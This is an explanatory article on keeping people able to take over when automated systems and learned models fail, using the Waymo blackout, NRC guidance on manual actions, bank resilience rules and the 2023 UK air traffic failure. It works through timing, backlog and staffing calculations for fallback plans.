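# Keeping people able to take over when learned models fail

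## What manual fallback is and why learned models complicate it

Manual fallback means that people do a task themselves, with simpler tools, when they cannot use or trust the automated system that normally does it. For example, pilots fly by hand after an autopilot disconnects, and hospital staff turn to paper when a records system goes down. Organisations now give much of their work to learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules a programmer wrote. These organisations usually count on people to step in if a model fails, but it is often unclear whether those people could.

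On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally ask a human for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked and the people answering them fell behind. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) said more than 1,500 cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. At least three got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

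Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that Waymo's remote workers normally answer questions the driving software sends them about particular situations on the road. During the San Francisco outage, they had a backlog of these questions, and responses on the company's hotline for police and firefighters were also delayed. Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. People had to go out and retrieve at least 63 of the cars, and city first responders retrieved at least two of those.

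The software had handled most of the signals, but there were too few people to help the cars because a single power cut left much of the fleet needing help within the same few hours. Waymo said that it had set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to its present scale. Outsiders cannot work out how large the staffing shortfall was because company representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars at a city hearing in March 2026.

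A takeover is the transfer of control from an automated system to a person, and it may take only a moment. Manual fallback is the work people do after that, which may have to continue until the next morning or the next quarter. Switching to another supplier's model is a different precaution because the work stays automated.

### Seconds, hours and months

What a fallback must contain depends mostly on how much time people have. When a car hands back control on a motorway, the time budget, or the interval between the request to take over and the moment the car needs a driver in control, is only seconds. That is too short to look anything up or call anyone. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control, Bainbridge (1983) argued that if a fault unfolds within a few seconds and without warning, the process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers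 cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. In somewhat slower failures, heavily rehearsed manual responses can give operators more time. If operators can leave the process alone for several minutes, they may be able to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.

Staff in a control room or hospital ward often have hours to take over. That is long enough to call in colleagues, find the paper forms and drop less urgent work, so success depends less on reflexes than on staff numbers and whether staff can still reach the information they need. Some of that time goes to understanding the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

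Replacing a supplier takes months, and the work falls more on the organisation than on any individual. The organisation has to end contracts, move data and perhaps hire people, but its staff also have time to relearn a skill that has lapsed. The San Francisco blackout involved all of these timescales. A car stopped in a junction needed an answer at once, the streets needed clearing that day, and Waymo was still explaining its changes to the city in March. Being ready on one timescale is little evidence of being ready on the others. A bank with a sound plan for changing suppliers by next summer may have nobody who can process this afternoon's payments by hand.

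### Why automation weakens the people it relies on

According to Bainbridge, a designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever "the designer cannot think how to automate". Their remaining job is usually to watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over requires practice. In the studies of process operators that she cited, experienced people moved a plant to a new setting with very few actions and the output changed smoothly, while novices made it oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the plant's response, because an odd movement could come from a fault or from the operator's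 own clumsy correction a moment earlier.

Knowledge also fades without use. People recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by operating it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for this experience. This loss through disuse is called skill decay, and it is a familiar worry about airline pilots.

Takeovers make these problems worse because they happen when something is already wrong. The operator has to take unusual actions, and so needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. But automation has removed the routine cases that used to serve as practice. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, and that their successors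 could not be expected to have the same skills.

She bases her argument on earlier research, mostly on process plants and cockpits, and gives no figure for how often takeovers fail. Her points about timing and overshoot concern continuous physical control and apply poorly to a loan officer whose scoring model is down, but her points about memory and about people being left with the hard cases apply much better.

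### What people lose by only watching

Someone running a process by hand also keeps a current mental picture of it, made up more of predictions and half-formed decisions than of readings. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley has spent decades studying this picture, called situation awareness, which involves noticing what matters, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. People who only monitor tend to lose it, and researchers describe them as out of the loop. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) attributes the loss to poor displays, to lapses of vigilance and complacency, and to the lower mental engagement of people who are not acting themselves. Slides from her company, SA Technologies, list a change in feedback as a further cause. Bainbridge had earlier written that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about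 half an hour on a display where very little happens.

Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, summarized this research as the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less aware its overseers are likely to be and the less able to take over. A person who has watched a system get things right for months has good reason to attend to something else. Better models therefore don't solve the problem. Endsley's 2023 remarks on the limits of AI have quickly become dated, but the conundrum predicts that people will be less ready to take over from a strong model than from a weak one.

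The evidence is uneven. Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing, but accident records cannot show how often pilots took over without trouble. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate arrangements in the laboratory that leave people part of the task to keep them involved. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* found only a few systematic studies of how the degree of automation affects people, with "somewhat mixed results".

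Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. A manager checking readiness will therefore learn little by asking staff whether they feel able to take over.

### What learned models change

Learned models have these same problems and add new ones, though several difficulties that people now associate with AI predate it.

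The most serious complication is that a model can be wrong without an alarm. When a service is down, users see an error message and know they need the fallback, but a model's wrong answer has the same form as a correct one. Older automation could hide faults too. Bainbridge, who wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", described controllers that compensated for a developing fault so well that operators saw no trend until the fault was beyond control. With hand-written rules, an engineer can at least compare the output with the rule. A learned model has no visible rule, and Endsley points out that even its developers may not know which features of a situation it relies on or what biases its training introduced. A human reviewer is only a partial safeguard, because people tend to anchor on a recommendation once they have seen it.

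The same opacity affects what people can fall back to. Suppose an insurer's old software sent every claim above €5,000 without a receipt to an investigator. If the software breaks, a clerk with a printed copy of the rule can do the same work slowly. But if a learned model has been scoring claims on hundreds of details, the clerk has no such rule to follow. The insurer can revive its earlier procedure, if someone kept it, or write a cruder one, but either will sort the claims differently from the model. This difference is one of degree, because some rule-based systems are also too large or too fast for anyone to run by hand.

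Suppliers can change or withdraw a model, as they can any software that runs on their own machines. Many disruptions of AI services have ordinary causes. OpenAI traced one that affected ChatGPT, its developer platform and its coding tool Codex to a configuration update that was incompatible with an internal service. Learned models have the particular problem that an update can change their judgements while every screen and file format stays the same. Users may then keep relying on an outdated idea of what the model does well, and Endsley notes that they may not even be aware of the change.

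Many organisations may also depend on the same model, which exposes them to common-cause failure, where one defect or event disables several supposedly separate systems at once. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok went down on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called this unusual, although single outages are common. eWeek compared the companies' timelines in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and found that all three services were affected together for 93 minutes. A firm that had planned to switch from one to another could have found both down.

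It is not settled whether the outages had a common cause. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported three separate explanations: a failure at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis, a routing error at OpenAI and an infrastructure problem at Anthropic. But SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* notes that Anthropic had agreed to rent an entire data centre from SpaceX. It also says users suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT in large numbers. If they were right, people using another model as a fallback helped to spread the failure.

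This kind of dependence long predates learned models. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage on 11 November 2026 that disrupted email and other workplace tools worldwide. Visible failures of AI services are becoming more common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports 51 high-disruption days across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. The count compares each day's complaints from US users with the service's own median, so growth in the number of users may explain part of the rise. It also misses silent errors, which users do not notice and so cannot report.

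### The conditions for a successful takeover

A takeover can succeed only if someone or something notices the failure, enough time remains to act, and the person taking over has the necessary information, controls and skill. During the San Francisco blackout, the remote staff knew that cars needed help but didn't have enough time, because requests arrived faster than they could answer them.

Since one missing condition is enough to defeat the takeover, the probabilities multiply. Each has to be conditional, meaning the chance that the condition holds given that the earlier ones did:

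P(success) = P(noticed) × P(time | noticed) × P(information and controls | noticed, time) × P(skill | all of the above)

If the four conditions had probabilities of, for illustration, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the product would be 0.58. About four takeovers in ten would fail, even though each condition is usually met.

| Change to the example | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
| Skill rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.66 |
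| Any one of the other conditions rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Skill rises from 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Noticing falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.32 |

The same improvement helps most when made to the weakest condition, which here is skill. Raising skill by 0.1 increases the chance of success slightly more than making any one of the other conditions perfect. But training alone can't raise that chance above 0.73, even if it makes skill perfect. To reach 0.9, all four conditions would have to be at about 0.97.

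The last row of the table shows a learned model whose errors are hard to see. With noticing at 0.5, the priorities change. Raising noticing by 0.1 brings the total to 0.39, while raising skill by 0.1 brings it only to 0.36. Drills in which an instructor announces the failure would train staff in skill, which matters less here than noticing.

The values in the formula are hard to estimate in practice because the conditions affect one another. When people notice a failure late, they have less time left to take over. If takeovers come mostly in difficult cases, as Bainbridge argued, a test of skill on routine cases will overstate the last factor. The conditions also differ in how much they cost to improve. An organisation that can buy a better alarm for much less than a year of regular practice may do well to start with the alarm, even where skill is the weaker condition.

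## Deciding which functions need a human fallback

No organisation can afford to keep people ready to take over everything its models do, so managers have to choose which functions get a human fallback. They can first list the functions that depend on automation, then state the harm if each one stops and the harm if it keeps running but goes wrong, and then set the longest interruption they can tolerate. Finally, they pick one of four responses for each function: a person takes over, an independent automatic system takes over, the function stops in a safe state, or the organisation accepts the loss.

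The list should name functions, such as disinfecting water, and not software products. One model may serve several functions, and a list of products would hide that. An imaginary water company might fill in its list like this:

| Function | Harm if it stops | Harm if it runs wrongly | Tolerable interruption | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the chlorine dose | Untreated water enters the supply | Too little or too much chlorine, with normal-looking screens | 30 minutes | A person takes over |
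| Relieving pressure surges in the mains | Pipes burst | Valves open needlessly | Seconds | Independent automatic backup |
| Driving a vehicle around the site | Deliveries wait | Someone is hit | A day | Safe stop |
| Forecasting leaks | Crews work in a poorer order | Crews dig in the wrong places | Weeks | Accept the loss |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has a similar but much more detailed procedure. Its *Branch Technical Position 7-19*, currently in Revision 9 (2024), gives reviewers a method for judging what happens when digital controls fail. Compliance is voluntary, but an applicant who departs from the criteria has to explain why the alternative is acceptable. The document covers digital control equipment in general, so applying it to learned models is an extrapolation.

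### Grading functions by the harm they can do

The NRC sorts systems into three grades of safety significance. The high grade covers safety-related equipment (a regulatory class with strict quality rules) that contributes significantly to plant safety, such as the system that shuts down the reactor. The lower grade covers safety-related equipment in a supporting role and equipment outside that class that still matters significantly to safety. Everything else falls into the lowest grade. A high-grade system always needs a detailed assessment of shared failures, but a lowest-grade system can go without one if the applicant shows that its failure would do no serious harm.

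Two systems in the same regulatory class can deserve very different levels of scrutiny, depending partly on what people could still do if each one failed. For example, the chiller that cools a plant's control room and the plant's shutdown system are both safety-related. But if the chiller fails, staff can control the temperature in other ways and, if necessary, shut down the plant.

A system's grade can rise when it is connected to a more significant system. NRC reviewers assess linked systems by the methods suited to the most significant one. At the water company, a leak-forecasting model that can also change settings on the dosing controller should get the same scrutiny as dosing.

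The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to the grades because "contribute significantly" had no objective threshold, according to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*. It wanted the guidance to cover only major safety systems such as reactor shutdown. The NRC kept all three grades. The objection about the threshold was reasonable, and an organisation drawing up its own grades can avoid the problem by stating harm in numbers, such as people affected or money lost, before anyone assigns a grade.

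### Assuming that the shared failure happens

Nuclear plants install several copies of important equipment so that one can fail without harm. But copies that run the same software give little protection against common-cause failure, because they all contain the same hidden defects.

The NRC considers these shared failures too unlikely for a plant's basic design to cover in full, but it still has applicants analyze their consequences. In one permitted method, the analyst sets the probability of the failure to 1 and calculates how much the plant's overall risk rises. The failure counts as not significant if it adds less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage and less than one in ten million per year to the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity. When industry complained that this approach could skew results, NRC staff replied that there was too little experience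 to estimate the probability of such failures reliably.

Similarly, a company that uses a learned model can rarely estimate how likely the next update is to introduce a serious error, but it can work out what would happen if it did.

Good test results are a weak reason to skip this step. The NRC lets an applicant rule out a shared defect by testing, but the tests must include every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. A very simple device might meet that standard, but a model that reads letters or camera images has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

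A partial failure can be harder to handle than a total one, so assuming total failure is not always the most cautious choice. The NRC gives the example of emergency cooling that starts in only one part of the plant while the display shows success. Operators may need longer to understand and correct this than if nothing had started. For the same reason, the water company should examine a dosing model that is wrong by a third as well as one that has crashed.

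### Choosing between the four responses

Human takeover suits work that varies too much for a simple machine, if there are minutes or hours to respond and few enough cases for the staff to handle. People can also notice situations that the system's designers didn't anticipate. But the organisation has to keep them in practice and have them on shift when the failure happens.

An automatic backup is the better choice when harm follows within seconds, or when a simple device can do the essential part of the job. The NRC accepts existing equipment as a backup, but it is stricter about equipment that is normally on standby than about equipment in continuous use. A fault in equipment that runs every day is likely to show up before an emergency. The backup must also be unlikely to fail from the same cause as the system it backs up. Where an applicant relies on differences between parts of one digital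 system, the NRC checks that the parts don't share power supplies, memory, communications or maintenance tools whose failure could disable both. By that standard, a learned model is a poor backup for another supplier's model if both run in the same data centre. A fixed upper limit on the chlorine dose, built into the pump, would be a much more independent backup, although it is much cruder than either model.

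Stopping works if the system has a state that is harmless and will remain so. The NRC mentions a watchdog timer, a device that can put equipment into a safe state when a regular signal from the control software fails to arrive. This catches software that has frozen, but a learned model that is wrong with high confidence will usually keep sending the signal. Designers also have to consider where the system will stop and how many others will stop with it. One stopped taxi is a nuisance, but the San Francisco blackout left more than a thousand stopped in the streets.

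Accepting the loss is reasonable when someone has calculated it and found it small. An applicant for a nuclear plant must show that the plant stays within set limits even if the shared failure coincides with another disturbance. If that disturbance is one engineers expect during the plant's life, the radiation released may not exceed 10% of the dose guideline and the main coolant boundary must hold. The water company's equivalent would be a manager's signed estimate of how much water would be wasted in a month without leak forecasts.

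These responses can also be combined. For the most critical functions, such as controlling the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the core, the NRC wants manual controls and displays in the main control room that are independent of the digital system. An automatic backup does not by itself remove that requirement, though an applicant may propose a different arrangement that would be equally safe.

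### What a manual action must satisfy

An applicant who chooses human takeover is asking for a credited manual action, meaning one that the safety case counts on. The NRC has four acceptance criteria:

1. The applicant has validated the action as feasible and reliable, using a recognised human-factors process.
2. The equipment that supports the action is unlikely to fail from the same cause as the automatic system.
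3. Operators can reach the equipment during the event, and it is of adequate quality and works in the conditions they would face.
4. The displays and controls are good enough to keep the plant within its operating limits.

Only the first of the four criteria is mainly about people. A plan that leaves well-trained staff with a blank screen would fail the other three.

The second criterion affects how manual controls are wired. In the water works, a controller receives sensor readings, calculates a dose and sends a command to the pump. If the "manual" button is on the controller's own screen, pressing it only sends a request to the controller, so a fault in the controller disables both the automatic dose and the button. A switch wired to the pump itself would still work. The NRC therefore says that manual controls should connect downstream of any equipment that the shared failure could affect.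 The switch also needs priority over the controller, or the faulty controller may reverse the operator's change a second later.

Operators also need information that doesn't depend on the failed system. A pump switch is of little use to an operator if the only chlorine reading comes through the failed controller, so the operator needs a separate meter or a hand-held test kit.

Office software can have the same weakness. An insurer may give its staff a button to override a claims model's decisions, but if the button works only after the model has returned a score, it is useless during an outage. Staff need another way to open the claim, record a decision and release the payment.

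### Working out the time margin

Time decides many of these cases. In its guidance on credited manual actions, the NRC (2016) has applicants compare the time available, which they get from an analysis of the plant, with the time required, which they get from a step-by-step analysis of what the operators do. The difference is the margin:

margin = time available − (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act)

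Suppose badly treated water leaves the works 30 minutes after the dosing model fails. Staff need 3 minutes to notice the failure, 5 to diagnose it, and 10 to walk to the pumps and set a fixed dose. The total is 18 minutes, which leaves a margin of 12.

A positive margin is not enough, because people make mistakes. One method that the NRC accepts is to set the margin at the time needed to recover from the worst single error that an operator could plausibly make. If a worker might set the wrong pump and need 8 minutes to discover and correct it, the company needs a margin of at least 8 minutes. Slower diagnosis soon uses up the difference:

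| Time to diagnose | Total time required | Margin | Room for the 8-minute error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 18 minutes | 12 minutes | Yes |
| 9 minutes | 22 minutes | 8 minutes | Just |
| 12 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| 17 minutes | 30 minutes | None | No |
| 20 minutes | 33 minutes | 3 minutes short | No |

If people take four extra minutes to think, no slack remains, even though the plan still appears to have 8 minutes to spare. The NRC considers any margin under about 30 minutes limited. It reviews actions with a limited margin more closely and expects at least two methods of checking the estimate before the final trials.

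Diagnosis is also the step that planners most easily underestimate. In a white paper on manual actions, the nuclear industry proposed that two separate alarms would let operators start the right procedure with minimal time for diagnosis. It counted the step as a single manipulation and allowed one minute for it. In the water works, that assumption would raise the calculated margin from 12 minutes to 16 without anyone working faster. The NRC (2008) replied that instantaneous diagnosis "does not seem realistic", because an accident combined with a shared failure would set off a cascade of alarms and slow the operators down. It also objected to the assumption that a failed computer display fails completely.

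Diagnosis may take even longer with a learned model, because the staff at the water works have to decide whether the model is wrong or the river water really is unusual.

The point from which available time is counted also matters. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide to actions outside the control room during fires, counts it from the cue that tells operators to act. That works for a fire alarm, but a silent error does its damage before any cue appears, so the count must start when the error does. If the only independent check on the chlorine is a laboratory sample every four hours, operators could take 240 minutes just to notice an error, and no amount of practice at the pumps would make the plan workable.

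### From feasible to reliable

In the fire guide, an action is feasible if people can complete it in the available time. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions and with a high success rate. The NRC explains that one success in three attempts would show that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

The difference arises partly because a demonstration leaves things out. Real operators may meet a locked door, a stiff handwheel, a bad radio or smoke, and some will be slower or more anxious than the crew that gave the demonstration. An expert panel convened by the NRC in 2004 suggested doubling the demonstrated time to allow for this. The 18-minute action would then need 36 minutes and would fail. The NRC published the exercise as an illustration and expressly declined to make the doubling a rule. The water company could therefore argue for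 a smaller factor, but it would have to give reasons.

For control-room actions, the NRC asks the applicant to estimate the times. People who did not make the estimates then test them by walking through the steps or using mock-ups. Next, operating crews perform the action in real time on a simulator that reproduces the plant. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available.

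Suppose four crews at the water works take 14, 16, 18 and 24 minutes. Their average is 18 minutes, as estimated, but the slowest crew's 24 minutes plus the 8-minute margin comes to 32, so the action fails. A manager who looked only at the average would have approved it, leaving the town dependent on which crew was on shift.

### Impact tolerances in banking

Banks start with the services their customers use. In 2021, the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority published a policy on operational resilience. Firms must identify their important business services, meaning services to outside users whose disruption could threaten the firm's soundness or the stability of the financial system. For each service, they set an impact tolerance, the greatest disruption they may allow, which must include a length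 of time. They then map the people, technology and suppliers behind the service and test whether they could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. The rules took effect in March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to comply fully.

This policy is most useful for the third step of the procedure, setting the tolerable interruption. A firm has to assume that the disruption has happened, whatever the cause, and decide when it becomes unacceptable. It has more freedom than a nuclear operator in how it responds, and does not have to choose a human fallback.

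When a tolerance is measured in hours, volume can also be a problem, which the reactor example doesn't show. Suppose a bank must release the day's payments within six hours and its fraud-screening model fails with 20,000 payments waiting. Ten trained people who can each check 30 payments an hour would get through 1,800, so the bank would miss its tolerance by a wide margin however skilled they were. It needs a simple rule that releases the low-risk payments, with people checking the rest.

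The length of a disruption is a poor measure of harm when a model keeps running but makes wrong judgments. The PRA allows firms to add other measures, such as the number or value of transactions affected, and a bank that relies on learned models has good reason to do so. Otherwise a fraud model could let thousands of fraudulent payments through while the service stayed within its tolerance. Banks' exit plans for leaving a supplier address a slower kind of loss.

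### What the AI rules require

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, the overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of people's tendency to rely too much on its output. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A model that acts as a safety component in water supply would generally count as high-risk.

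These duties concern stopping and overruling a model, but they do not directly require anyone to be able to do its work afterwards. A hospital could give a well-trained doctor full authority to switch off a system that sorts patients by urgency and still have no one ready to sort the patients who arrive in the next hour. Article 15 comes closer to addressing this gap. It lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to make a system robust, but does not require any particular one.

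The Act became law in 2024, and most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until a company knows the outcome of that proposal, it cannot say when Article 14 will apply to a particular system.

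Operators of industrial plants also have international guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote it in collaboration with the other seven. The agencies warn, among other dangers, that models of an industrial process can drift over time and that AI can bypass safety processes. They advise operators to keep people overseeing the AI and to include the AI in their incident response plans. The guidance creates no legal duty of its own.

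### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

All of these schemes have the same weakness. It is easy to write "staff will take over manually" in a plan, and readers can't tell from that sentence whether anyone has tried it.

In its white paper on reactors, the industry proposed that applicants rely on analysis and commit to validating it on a simulator after they were licensed. NRC staff asked why validation should be delayed and requested guidance on what would follow if it failed. Their current method still allows some final trials after approval, especially for new designs whose simulators do not exist yet, but only as a binding condition and after earlier checks. Plants already in operation must normally finish the trials before they rely on the manual action. If no manual strategy works, the NRC tells applicants to consider automation instead.

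Naming a competent person doesn't guarantee that they will be available either. The NRC describes a plant where the senior operator assigned to lead the fire brigade left for a drug test. A fire broke out while he was away, and he stayed at the test because earlier messages had stressed that anyone who failed to finish in time would count as unfit for duty. The brigade worked without a leader for about 30 minutes. Nobody had checked whether the operator's other obligations could conflict with his role in the fire plan.

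Validating a human fallback properly takes work. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation of its fire actions, runs to 98 pages and includes photographs of the equipment that operators would handle. Few organisations could do this for every function on their list, so there is good reason to grade the functions first and rely on people as the fallback for only a few.

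The NRC's criteria also have limits as evidence. NRC staff and contractors based the fire guide on past incidents, existing methods of analysing human error and their own experience, not on data about how often validated actions succeed in real emergencies. The simulator method suits a reactor, with its defined accidents and written procedures, better than a claims office, which sees a different mix of cases every day. Such an office could still give staff a sample of past cases with the model switched off and measure how many they decide correctly in an hour.

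A water company or an insurer can apply the central rule without adopting the whole 98-page document. It records beside each human fallback in its plan how long staff actually took, how many cases they handled, the date, and the smallest crew that managed it. If it has no such figures for a function, it should treat that function as having no fallback and choose again from the other three responses. The figures also go out of date. The NRC expects plants to keep monitoring whether operators can still perform a credited action, because changes to equipment, procedures or training can undo an earlier success.

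## Designing a fallback that runs at reduced capacity

People working by hand can rarely keep up with the system they replace. A fallback plan that requires them to do all of its work fails as soon as a queue builds up. Managers instead need a reduced-capacity mode, in which staff handle less work, or simpler work, than the automated system does. They have to decide in advance which work stops, who gives the order, what tools and data staff will have, when the mode begins, and what must be true before it ends.

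### How a backlog grows

Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims an hour and its claims model fails for six hours. Staff can decide 30 claims an hour by hand, so the other 70 join a queue:

backlog = (arrivals − manual capacity) × length of outage = (100 − 30) × 6 = 420

When the model returns, the insurer can process 120 claims an hour, but 100 new ones still arrive. Only the spare capacity of 20 reduces the backlog:

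time to clear = backlog ÷ (normal capacity − arrivals) = 420 ÷ 20 = 21 hours

The six-hour outage therefore disrupts the service for 27 hours. The insurer can shorten this in several ways, and some work much better than others:

| Change to the example | Claims waiting when the model returns | Hours to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 420 | 21 |
| Arrivals fall to 50 an hour during the outage | 120 | 6 |
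| Manual capacity doubles to 60 | 240 | 12 |
| Normal capacity rises to 140 | 420 | 10.5 |
| Arrivals have grown to 110 an hour since the plan was written | 480 | 48 |

Halving the arrivals helps more than doubling the staff. The last row shows how a plan sized for past volume fails. Volume has grown by only 10%, but recovery takes more than twice as long because the growth has used up half the spare capacity.

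Halving the arrivals keeps 300 claims out of the queue, and the six-hour figure holds only if they stay out. If customers submit those claims as soon as the model returns, the insurer again has 420 waiting and needs 21 hours. To avoid this, it has to settle the 300 claims some other way or spread them over quieter days.

### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control, lost its automatic processing of flight plans. The case is good evidence about how to design fallbacks, but weak evidence about how learned models fail, because the system was conventional software with hand-written logic.

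The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, asked an independent panel to investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software had to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, had added waypoints to the plan, so the software looked for an exit point that was also in the airline's original. It accepted DVL, the code for Deauville in France, but the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it.

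The software shut itself down to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup took over, read the same plan and shut down as well. All this took about 20 seconds.

In a busy hour, the automatic system handled 700 to 800 flight plans. Staff could enter about 60 by hand, using seven terminals at the Swanwick control centre. NATS had provided and staffed those terminals to correct the few plans that the software rejected. The Prestwick centre also had terminals, but its staff were not trained to enter complete plans. According to NATS's own investigation, flight-plan processing had once been mostly manual, but the company largely automated it in 2004.

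An insurer can leave claims in a queue, but controllers cannot leave aircraft waiting in the air for their paperwork. NATS had to cut arrivals, and it did so by limiting the number of flights:

| Local time | Limit for UK airspace |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops, no limit yet |
| 11:00 | 360 flights an hour |
| 12:30 | 60 flights an hour |
| 13:00 | 30 flights an hour |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the limits |
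| 18:03 | NATS removes the last limit |

In its preliminary report, NATS estimated that airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day and that about 575 of the 5,500 flights that operated were delayed. The CAA estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 who waited more than three hours.

People could do less than a tenth of the work by hand. About three-quarters of the day's planned flights still operated because many had used the automatic system before it failed or after it returned, and others relied on data it had already stored. The panel found no reports of safety incidents caused by the failure, so the fallback kept aircraft safe even though most of the service was lost.

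### Choosing what to stop

NATS gave priority to aircraft already in the air, because controllers need accurate data to keep them apart. Staff spent most of their effort updating the data for those flights and left many new flight plans unentered. The most urgent updates were for aircraft due to enter UK airspace within 30 to 40 minutes. The limits applied only to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, so staff also had to leave room for long-haul flights that they could not hold on the ground.

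Managers had considered setting separate limits for many small areas of airspace, which would have let through a similar number of flights. They chose simple national limits instead because they thought so many local ones would be too hard to apply and monitor. Even under pressure, staff could apply the national limits and look for individual flights that could safely be exempted. NATS counted 365 such exemptions while the limits were in force.

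The insurer can rank claims by how much harm a delay would cause. A family whose home has flooded may need money for a hotel tonight, but the owner of a scratched car can wait a week. The insurer can also simplify the work by having staff check only the policy and the photographs, make a partial payment, and settle the full amount later. The later settlement adds a second task for each claim handled this way, so the backlog calculation should include it.

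### Who decides, and when

At 10:00, about an hour and a half after the failure, NATS's senior engineer on duty met the managers responsible for airspace capacity and control-room operations, and they agreed on what limits to impose if the fault continued. But nobody was in overall charge of the incident, and the CAA panel listed this among the reasons the repair took so long.

Engineers escalated the problem one support level at a time. The specialist on call could not restart the hardware remotely and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. Nobody contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four hours. The company estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes. Its engineers understood how the flight-plan software interacted with the message system that fed it. Each time the two reconnected, the message system resent the same troublesome plan.

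NATS calculated that having an engineer already on site might have led to a solution by 11:23, assuming the later steps still took the same amount of time. That would have been too late to change the decision to impose limits, but it could have spared airlines the much tighter limits that followed.

NATS could also work from stored data, because its main system always held flight data for the next four hours. This data became less accurate from the moment the updates stopped, since aircraft change their routes, speeds and departure times. NATS estimated that manual updating falls too far behind after about two hours, however much data is stored, although some staff had thought they had nearly four hours before they needed to limit traffic. It concluded that storing more data would bring little or no benefit, because people would have more outdated entries to correct.

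Limits also take time to work, because they cannot stop a flight that has already left. The latest safe moment to begin is therefore earlier than the moment at which staff become overwhelmed:

latest start = time until the queue is too long − time for a cut in demand to take effect

If the insurer can tolerate 140 waiting claims, it reaches that limit in two hours. If customers take an hour to respond to a notice asking them to delay minor claims, the insurer must publish the notice after one hour, when only 70 are waiting.

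Airlines and airports wanted an earlier warning from NATS, even of faults that might soon disappear. Some regional airports learned of the failure from BBC News. NATS worried that precautionary warnings would cause more disruption than they prevented. The panel recommended that NATS consider giving earlier notice, with regular updates. A false alarm disrupts less if an airline responds by calling in spare staff than if it cancels flights.

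Downtime alone is a poor trigger for a learned model's fallback. The insurer could also have staff check 50 random decisions each day and switch to the reduced mode if more than five are wrong. It should set that limit beforehand, because managers facing a long queue will have a reason to accept six errors.

### More people or less work

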